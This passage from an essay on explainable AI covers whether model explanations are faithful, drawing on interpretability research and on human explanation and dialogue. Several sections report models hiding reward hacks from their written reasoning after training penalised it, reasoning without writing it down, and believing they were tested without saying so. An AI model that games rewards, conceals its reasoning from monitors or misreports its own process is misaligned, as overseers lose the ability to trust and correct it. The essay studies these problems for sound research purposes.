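- An exact path dealt only with the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

The researchers also asked Claude to give the sum in one word and then explain how it got it. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the one-word answer in this longer conversation and found the same features active as before. Claude had described the method that schools teach instead of the one it had used.

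Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data. It learned to do sums through training that adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, which could produce any method that worked. Claude could therefore give a false explanation without intending to deceive.

A graph of an imitation network only suggests how the original works, so the researchers also altered features inside Claude to see whether its output changed as expected from the graph. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as journal citations. One journal was founded in 1960, so its volume numbers count up from 1959, and volume 36 appeared in 1995 (59 + 36 = 95). When the researchers swapped this feature for the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed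 from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

A similar swap could test Claude's own explanation. Suppose an experimenter replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2, which add up to 3 with no carry. If Claude used the school method, the tens digit would also drop and the answer would be 83. If the rough path supplies the size of the sum, the answer should be 93. The change from 1995 to 1998 can't show which method Claude used, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

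Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from this kind of analysis for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successful graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The feature names are also human interpretations. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) argues that interpretability research in general treats abstractions and statistical artefacts as concrete realities. This objection is weaker where altering a feature changes the answer as researchers predicted, although a different description might fit the same results.

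Other models may add by a different method, which also isn't the one taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that these models add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers, a bit like adding hours on a clock face.

### Planting a hint

An easier test of faithfulness uses only the model's text. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

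The usual measure is the share of switches in which the model mentions the hint. Suppose 50 of 200 answers switch to the hinted option when a hint is added, and 15 of the 50 explanations mention it. The rate is then 15/50, or 30%. But a model's answers vary a little from one run to the next. If 5 answers would have switched to that option anyway, the hint caused only about 45 switches, and the rate is closer to 15/45, or 33%. The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. For example, "The user suggests C, but I'll check" refers to the hint without stating that it affected the answer.

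Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They began their prompts with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then chose A more often and wrote reasons for choosing it. In one case, the question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence, and A was "implausible". The model chose A and wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or golf. When the examples lacked the pattern, it had correctly accepted the sentence as being about soccer. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

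Planted hints might exaggerate the problem, since few real questions contain them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when a user asks whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the user swaps the rivers, giving plausible reasons each time. The two sets of reasons can't both explain how it compared the lengths. The study found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. Models that write a long chain of thought were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

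Researchers can also edit the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes into it, and then let the models finish. If a serious mistake in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may not have needed the reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models often reached the correct answer despite such changes. These results are hard to interpret because a model that silently corrects a mistake also gets the right answer. In that case the model did use the text, but its explanation leaves out the correction.

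All of these tests compare outputs with other outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who remark that such tests can be seen as measuring consistency rather than what happens inside the model. A pass is therefore limited evidence that an explanation is faithful. For example, Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 is consistent with its answer, and no test on the text alone would reveal that Claude didn't carry the 1. A failure is more informative, because if a hint changed the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has left out a cause, whatever happened inside the model.

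### Newer models

*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, reviews earlier results. One team found that three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without a written reasoning stage. But the team used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion, on a single set of exam questions. A model might mention the user's opinion but fail to mention an answer key it found in a file.

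Where a model mentions a hint also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers cases where the reasoning and the final answer differ in faithfulness. If the bank's model mentioned the applicant's postcode in its reasoning but not in the letter, an auditor who could read the reasoning would see it, but the applicant wouldn't.

*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. The most capable models are becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder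 to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### When training penalises the explanation

One obvious remedy is to have the grader read the model's reasoning during training and penalise anything bad in it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives some evidence of what this does, from a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results.

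Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

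A rough calculation shows how misleading the drop in vocabulary was. Suppose the model produced 100 hacks in an initial period, and the number of hacks then rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks in total | 100 | 126 |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

On these assumptions, the number of hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, and the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. The 61% drop is in word counts, so the model may have written less about each hack or used other terms for it. Anyone who tracked progress by searching the reasoning for words like "cheat" would have thought the training was working.

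In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the grader the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the drop, although it comes from only one small run. Dragan and Popa use it to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same worry applies to letters that explain loan decisions to applicants. If the bank penalised its model for mentioning postcodes, the model could learn to leave them out of the letters but still use them in its decisions. The bank would do better to penalise decisions that change when only the postcode changes.

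A model may also be able to control its reasoning without any such penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability. A high score makes a clean chain of thought less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model hides anything.

### Training a model to report on itself

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, one response is to train them on true explanations instead. Li, Guo and colleagues took this approach in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), using existing interpretability methods to produce reference explanations. For example, they removed part of an input, recorded whether the model's output changed, and trained the model to describe the effect. After training on tens of thousands of such examples, models could answer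 some new questions of the same kind.

Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. This suggests that a model draws on some access to its own internals. But the model is trained on the results of interpretability methods, so if a method wrongly indicates that a word had no influence, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

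*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*) tests models for self-knowledge they weren't trained to have. Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at a suitable injection strength. That is far too often to be a lucky guess, but not often enough for a bank to rely on the model's reports about itself.

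### Turning internal activity into text

Other tools translate a model's internal activity into words without relying on the model's own account. A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, called its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a translator built from two copies of the model. One copy turns the activations into a description in plain English. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

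A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. Training could, in principle, lead the two copies to use a private code in which a sentence about a wedding stands for something else, and the score would still be high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness or readability, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, for instance about a user's occupation when the conversation contained clues to it.

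They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't write this anywhere. They then checked these cases by other means, such as varying the prompt. In another test, automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with the tool did better than those without it. Tests with a planted problem are stronger evidence than a description that just reads well, because researchers can compare the results with a known answer.

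Anthropic researchers also use a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out single words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use it to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, whether or not it does. The lens is built by calculating how small changes in the model's activations would affect its later output, then averaging over many positions in text. The researchers also alter the patterns it finds to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

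According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report the concepts in this set of patterns when asked what it is thinking about, but is less able to report the rest of its internal activity. If the features that add 6 and 9 belong to the less reportable part, that would help explain why Claude described the school method. This is a guess, but it fits the way people can add small numbers without being able to say how their brains do it.

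The lens is also sometimes wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in the text contribute very noisy calculations that corrupt the average, and that the tool sometimes reads out spurious words. Their improved version groups similar activations, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out the spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But even a correct word doesn't show what role the concept played in the model's decision. If the lens reads "debt" while the bank's model processes an application, the debt may have counted against the applicant, or the model may merely have read about it.

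In a December 2026 update, Lindsey reported that his team at Anthropic had found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve, but that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on deployed models, though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for establishing why a model did something.

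### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still be useful

Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers gets the steps wrong, but anyone who believed it would correctly predict Claude's answer to most two-digit sums. In Marr's terms, the explanation is right at the computational level but wrong at the algorithmic level. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to know what Claude will answer.

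Claude's explanation that it carries digits would be a poor guide to its mistakes. If the rough path had estimated 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and Claude would probably have answered 85. A person who believed the explanation would look for errors in sums that involve a carry, but a bad estimate can also cause errors in sums that don't.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measured how well explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 help people predict a model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. The study found that the models' explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that the more convincing ones weren't more accurate. Newer models may well do better, but the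 result is a reason to test readers' predictions instead of asking them whether an explanation seems helpful.

The bank could run such a test on its own model. If a letter gives two missed payments as the deciding reason, the bank can rerun the application without them, as in the earlier check on job history. If the refusal depends on the missed payments in the way the letter implies, the letter helps predict the model and also passes a test of faithfulness, because it correctly identifies something the decision depends on. This weakens the argument that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, at least for prediction. An explanation that keeps predicting a model correctly as the inputs change must reflect some of the real causes, even if it gets the intermediate steps wrong.

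Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, make a better argument, about monitoring, in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025). They argue that simple hints are a misleading test. A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without writing anything about it, but if using a hint takes several steps of calculation, the model may need to write them down, where a reader can see them. They found that models nearly always revealed their use of hints that were complex enough. This would make the chain of thought most informative about difficult schemes, which people most want to catch. But this depends on models needing to write out their steps, and Claude Mythos 5.2 can already do much more without writing than its predecessors could.

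Explanations can also be useful as justifications. If a model writes a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check every line, and it makes no difference whether the model found the proof in that order. People can check some of a loan letter in the same way. The applicant can confirm the missed payments, and the bank can check whether people with two missed payments often fail to repay.

That doesn't help an applicant who suspects that their postcode decided the case. As with the loan officer who reacted to an accent, the reason in the letter could be sound without being the real one. Only a rerun with a different postcode would show whether the postcode changed the decision.

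## What makes an explanation human-aligned

Rerunning an application can confirm that a refusal letter gives a real cause, but the letter may still not answer the applicant's question. A definition of human-aligned explanation should therefore start from how people explain things to each other. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject and concluded that people's explanations are contrastive, that people select a few causes from many, that bare probabilities seldom help, and that explaining is a social activity.

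### How people explain things to each other

A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?", where "that" is the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule is that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening.

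People also leave out most causes. Miller mentions a story about a fatal car crash that contains more than 20 events and 30 causes in only a few paragraphs. In experiments, people tend to pick the unusual causes. They explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals rather than the oxygen in the atmosphere, since every shuttle launches into oxygen. They also favour deliberate acts. In a study by Hilton and colleagues, people rated "someone sprayed the road on purpose" as a better explanation of an accident on an icy road than an accidental spill or a storm.

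Probabilities matter to whether an explanation is true, but they explain little by themselves. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. A lender would make the same mistake if it told a rejected applicant that it refuses most applicants like them.

Explaining is social because people fit what they say to what they think the listener already knows. The philosopher Paul Grice set out maxims that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to follow: say what you have good reason to think true, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. Dazeley and colleagues cite Grice when they warn against giving too much detail. If a speaker misjudges what the listener knows, the listener can correct them by asking follow-up questions. Keenan and Sokol observe that XAI researchers adopted contrastive explanation,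 mostly as counterfactuals, but largely neglected dialogue.

Miller's review also covers which explanations people find good. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people prefer explanations that fit what they already believe, cite few causes and account for many facts. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this with a story about a woman who had gained weight, felt tired and was nauseous. People preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to a combination of three causes (she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus). That could be good reasoning, because three causes together are usually less likely than one. To test this, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told people how common each disease was and made the combination more likely than the single cause. The preference for the single cause weakened but didn't disappear.

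People explain behaviour by intentions even when there are none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes' intentions, emotions and personalities. De Graaf and Malle argue that people will expect explanations of artificial agents in these terms too. Such explanations suit a robot that weighs goals, but the loan formula has no goals, so "it wanted to avoid risk" could be true only of the people who wrote it.

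### The applicant and the friend

Suppose the refused applicant has a friend who also earns 40,000. The friend has a higher debt-to-income ratio, 45%, but no missed payments. The friend's score is 8 − 4.5 − 0 = 3.5, so the lender approves the loan. The applicant, who scored 1.5, asks why.

| Input | Applicant | Friend | Attribution against the average applicant | Attribution against the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
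| Income | 40,000 | 40,000 | −2 | 0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 35% | 45% | −0.5 | +1 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −2.25 | −3 |
| Difference in score | | | −4.75 | −2 |

Compared with the average applicant, income and missed payments count about equally against the applicant. Compared with the friend, only the missed payments do, and the debt ratio is in the applicant's favour. "Your income was low" is true of the formula, but it can't explain why the friend got a loan on the same income. By Lipton's rule, the missed payments are the explanation, because they helped cause the refusal and the friend has none.

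The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. The applicant could ask why the lender refused rather than approved the application, why the friend got a different answer, or why the lender said no this year after saying yes last year. A rise in the applicant's debts might be the best answer to the last question but a poor answer to the one about the friend.

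An explainer still has to decide how much weight to give each missed payment. Chockler and Halpern measure a cause's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause would change the outcome. Removing either of the applicant's two missed payments lifts the score to 3, so N is 0 and each payment is fully responsible. An otherwise identical applicant with three missed payments would score 0. One payment would have to be removed before removing a second changed the outcome, so each would have a responsibility of one half. Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that this measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people divided responsibility within a team.

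Software has to identify the right foil before it can use it. If someone asks "why was I refused?", Lipton showed that explaining the refusal as opposed to no refusal, the obvious default, amounts to listing every cause. It is usually easier to ask the applicant what they expected. If they are comparing themselves with a friend, the lender can't open the friend's file for them, but it could let them type in the friend's figures.

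### Whether machines should explain as people do

Miller's case for building AI explanations on these findings has roughly this form:

1. People explain things to each other contrastively, selectively and socially.
2. People understand explanations of this kind better than other kinds.
3. AI systems that explain decisions to people should therefore explain them in the same ways.

Good evidence supports the claim about how people explain. Chin-Parker and Cantelon, for example, asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. Those who explained mentioned fewer features, and chose ones that set the category apart. But the claim has limits. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions have no foil, because a curious person may just want to know how a fact fits into the world. Miller also restricted his review to everyday explanations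 of particular events, which excludes an auditor's request to know everything the lender's formula does.

The claim about understanding is weaker, because many of the experiments measured which explanations people preferred rather than what they understood afterwards. Kulesza and colleagues did measure understanding, using a program that recommended songs. They varied the accuracy of its explanations and the number of underlying causes included. People who received accurate and complete explanations best understood how the program worked, although this took more effort. That counts against leaving causes out, at least for someone who wants to learn how a system works in general, but the applicant who asks about the friend needs much less.

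Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because people's explanations have faults that a machine shouldn't copy. Lombrozo's participants often chose a simple cause over a more likely combination of causes. In another experiment, people judged "Fred was hungry and had money" a more probable explanation of a restaurant visit than "Fred was hungry", although two things can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. People also tend to explain others' behaviour by character and overlook circumstances. A lender's program that did the same might describe an applicant as unreliable when its only evidence is a record of two missed payments.

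The argument supports choosing which true causes to mention based on the explainee's question. It doesn't justify citing a false cause just because people would find it natural.

### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices.

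An explanation from an AI system can make people more confident than they should be. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites studies in which people who engaged with explanations seemed to believe they understood them and became overconfident in their decisions, even when the explanations contained no useful information. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) similarly found, using eye tracking, that when the software explained its advice, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. The study concludes that the explanation probably served as reassurance.

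In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers that the model DeepSeek R1 had given to hard exam questions. Some people also saw R1's written reasoning, while others saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. In 83% of cases, people said that V3's argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. But V3 had only argued for R1's answer, so its argument didn't describe how R1 had reached it.

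This lends some support to Dazeley and colleagues' warning that a system rewarded for pleasing its user may put satisfaction ahead of truth. A model trained on these helpfulness ratings would learn to write arguments more like V3's.

### True explanations that mislead by omission

Grice's maxims help to show when an explanation's omissions are harmful. Listeners expect a cooperative speaker to mention whatever is relevant, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. If the lender mentions only the missed payments, the applicant will probably conclude that nothing else could have changed the result.

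That conclusion would be false in the comparison with the friend. The applicant's debt ratio looks like an advantage there, so a strictly contrastive answer would either omit it or present it as good news. Yet lowering the ratio to 20% would have been enough for approval, and the applicant can still change it, unlike the missed payments. The answer that best fits the question therefore would not tell the applicant what would help most with the next application.

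Leaving out the weight of income does no such harm, because the applicant already knows that the friend earns the same. Before omitting a fact, a lender could ask whether it would change what the applicant believes about their options or what they do next. If so, the explanation should include it, even if that makes the answer longer and less elegant.

### Evidence for and against several options

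Miller has since argued that explanations should do more to help people make decisions. In a 2023 proposal, he compares two friends who give advice, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster, because it makes a recommendation and then justifies it. Miller proposes AI that works like Prudence instead, which he calls evaluative AI.

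Miller's example is a program that helps a doctor diagnose a patch of skin. Of seven possible conditions, the program rules out the unlikely ones and leaves perhaps three, without choosing between them. The doctor can see which facts support each one and which count against it. Miller draws on a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything didn't do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

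One way to put numbers on evidence is the weight of evidence, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used to build a tool of this kind:

Weight of evidence = log [P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact, if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 20% of the lender's past borrowers who defaulted had two missed payments on record when they applied, and only 5% of those who repaid did. Two missed payments then have a weight of log(0.20/0.05) = log 4, or about 1.4, for the hypothesis that the applicant will default. If one borrower defaulted for every ten who repaid, the missed payments raise the odds of default from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10, and the probability from 9% to 29%. A loan officer can see from this that the missed payments are a serious warning, but that most such applicants would still repay.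 The officer might then consider a smaller loan, or check the record first. The officer could more easily overlook those options if the program only recommended refusal and defended it.

Miller thinks this suits important, infrequent decisions, when the person responsible has time to explore. He doesn't recommend it for every decision because it takes more mental effort, and people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The lender makes the lending decision, but a refused applicant still has to choose between disputing the record, paying off debts and going elsewhere, and could use evidence about each.

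### Tests of the proposal

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, with help from a model that was wrong about half of the houses. When people saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it, they agreed with 74% of its wrong predictions. When they saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no recommendation, they agreed with 53%. However, they also disagreed with 24% of its correct predictions, up from 18%.

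A third group saw only the evidence about the model's preferred price, without being told which price it was. They agreed with wrong predictions 54% of the time, about as often as the group shown evidence on every option, but they disagreed with correct ones 41% of the time. Hiding the recommendation therefore seems to explain the fall in over-reliance, while the evidence on every option helped people keep using the model when it was right.

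Assuming these rates hold, showing people evidence without a recommendation would lead to fewer mistakes overall than showing them recommendations only if the model were wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. If the model were right 90% of the time, people would make mistakes in about 27% of cases with the evidence alone and 23% with recommendations. Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the true price was high.

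Overall accuracy may hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. Imagine two fraud investigators who each see equal numbers of guilty and innocent customers. One flags 60% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, and the other flags 90% and 40%. Both are right 75% of the time, but one of them accuses four times as many innocent people. Psychologists measure the difference with a threshold, *c*:

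*c* = −½ × [Z(share of guilty flagged) + Z(share of innocent flagged)]

Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The cautious investigator has a *c* of about 0.5, and the other has a *c* of about −0.5.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used this measure with 290 people who judged whether a set of words contained a certain theme. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Compared with people who had no AI help, those who saw a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation had one 0.34 lower. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold only 0.09 lower, which could easily be chance. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

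Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. But the baseline threshold was very high, about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people towards the neutral value of 0. That shift would be bad in a fraud investigation, where a false accusation does great harm, but might be good in screening for a treatable disease.

Palod and colleagues tried a related idea, showing people arguments both for and against an AI's answer. People shown these arguments accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, while people who saw only the answer accepted 54.2%. With 25 people in each group and roughly a hundred judgements of wrong answers, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. In the paper's figures, both these arguments and summaries of the model's reasoning improved people's judgement of right and wrong answers, though the summaries helped less with each. The paper's text says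 only the arguments improved both. In an exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments for both possible answers also did better when the model's own guess was wrong.

Recommendations may help in emergencies. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical providers simulated cases of badly injured children and very little time. A display that summarised the patient's information didn't significantly improve their decisions. A display that also gave a recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% compared with no AI support, but the two displays didn't differ significantly. The summary didn't set out evidence for and against each treatment, and Miller had excluded rushed decisions anyway, so the study mainly tests the limits of his proposal.

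Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the development of a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Its developers had struggled to explain the model to clinicians' satisfaction. The clinicians came to trust the system after seeing a simple graph of its predictions, which they could compare with their own assessments. Only three clinicians tested the system, on nine infants, and their trust doesn't show that their decisions improved. Still, the study suggests that experts may care more about being able to check a system than about hearing how it works.

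### A working definition

An explanation is human-aligned to the extent that it answers a person's question in terms that fit what they already know, accurately describes what produced the output, and gives them a way to check and dispute it.

A human-aligned explanation needs both fit and faithfulness. A false explanation can fit perfectly, as V3's arguments did, and a lender could meet the faithfulness requirement by sending everyone the formula. The explainee also needs a way to challenge the explanation, because they usually can't tell from the text whether it is false or leaves out something important. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes one way to do this, in which a system presents its evidence as arguments for or against each option and people can contest those arguments.

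The applicant who asked about the friend might get this answer: "Your friend had no missed payments, and we have two on record for you. Your debts are lower than your friend's, but a debt-to-income ratio of 20% would still have been enough for approval. If either missed payment is a mistake, send us proof and we will score your application again." The answer starts with the contrast the applicant asked about and adds the one omitted fact that could change their plans. The lender can check each statement against the formula, and the applicant can dispute the payment record.

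When the criteria conflict, faithfulness should take priority over fit. An explainer may simplify, but shouldn't replace the real cause with one that is easier to accept. If nobody knows what produced an output, the explainer should say so and present any supporting reasons as a justification, not as the cause. An explanation should also be longer when a short one would leave the person unable to challenge the decision, though the extra detail can often wait until they ask for it.

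Miller suggests in his review that if the goal is to build trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than being faithful to its true cause. He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it leads people to act in some positive way. This is hard to accept for a refused loan, because the lender would decide what counts as positive.

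*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) values an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions, measured in one analysis as the difference in accuracy with and without it. By that standard, an unfaithful explanation could be good if it led to better choices. But people could decide better on average and still believe something false about the system, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg raised with their example of invented reasons and gibberish. The false belief would matter as soon as someone tried to contest a decision.

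The definition doesn't require a case to have a single true explanation, though Keenan and Sokol would object to the standard because they hold that no case has one. The missed payments and the debt ratio are both faithful explanations of the refusal, and which should come first depends on the applicant's question, but the story about changing jobs too often is false whatever the applicant asks.

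## How an explanatory conversation works

To give a good short answer to the applicant who asked why a friend got a loan, the lender had to know that the applicant was comparing two people, already knew what the friend earned, and hadn't heard that a debt-to-income ratio of 20% would have been enough. An explainer can find out such things in a conversation but has to guess them when writing a letter.

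### What conversation adds to a single explanation

An applicant talking to a loan officer can ask about anything the first answer left unclear. If they take "debt-to-income ratio" to mean the total they owe, the officer may notice and correct the misunderstanding. The applicant can also challenge the answer, for instance by saying that the bank caused one of the missed payments. These questions, misunderstandings and challenges give the officer evidence of what the applicant knows. For example, someone who asks what counts as a missed payment probably didn't follow an explanation that relied on the term.

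A chat window doesn't provide these things by itself. The lender's "what if" chatbot might treat every question as new. Suppose the applicant asks about a debt ratio of 25%, is told "refused", and then asks what would happen if they also earned 45,000. A person would keep the ratio at 25%, which gives a score of 9 − 2.5 − 3 = 3.5 and an approval. A chatbot that doesn't store the first question resets the ratio to 35%, gets 2.5 and answers "refused" again, which is correct for a 35% ratio but doesn't answer the applicant's question.

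In *Conversational XAI*, Garofalo, Fantini and colleagues say that a conversational system must at least understand the user's intent and reply appropriately in natural language. The forgetful chatbot would meet this standard on the user's first question but fail on the second. A more demanding test is whether the explainee's earlier questions and objections change what the system tells them next.

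People have long wanted such systems. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) reviewed programs that gave expert advice and explained it with an edited trace of their reasoning, much as MYCIN did. Gilbert judged these traces helpful for debugging but of limited value to most users, and described work on embedding explanations in a dialogue.

### Models of explanatory dialogue

The psychologist Denis Hilton divided explaining into diagnosis, which is finding a cause, and the explanation itself, which is conveying that cause to someone. This division is much like Miller's between cognitive and social processes. Dazeley and colleagues cite Hilton's view that people don't accept an explanation just because it is correct, since they also care whether it is relevant and useful. This view helps explain why some true explanations fail, but it doesn't cover how the two parties should take turns.

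In *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, the philosopher Walton (2011) set rules for when a party may request or offer an explanation and which moves must follow. The dialogue has an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage, and it succeeds if the explainer has passed on an understanding to the explainee. To test that understanding, the parties switch to an "examination dialogue". Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, add that people can use arguments as evidence for an explanation. If an applicant doubts the missed payments, for example, the officer could argue for that part of the explanation by producing the account records.

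Walton derived his rules from theory, while Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) started from transcripts in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and Supreme Court hearings. They labelled each part of the dialogues by hand, for example as a why-question or a counter-argument, and worked out which types tend to follow which.

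In the resulting protocol, a dialogue opens with a question or an unprompted explanation. The explainer can answer a question straight away or ask for clarification first. The explainee can then acknowledge the answer, ask for more or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation, and the explanation can resume when the argument ends. Arguments were common in conversations between people, except in the question-and-answer sessions, but rare in conversations with chatbots.

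Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes. An agent tracked the opponent's eyes, predicted the opponent's plans and told the player what it predicted. A hidden researcher wrote the agent's messages. In one exchange, the agent predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston, and the player objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The agent agreed, because the opponent's gaze was now on El Paso.

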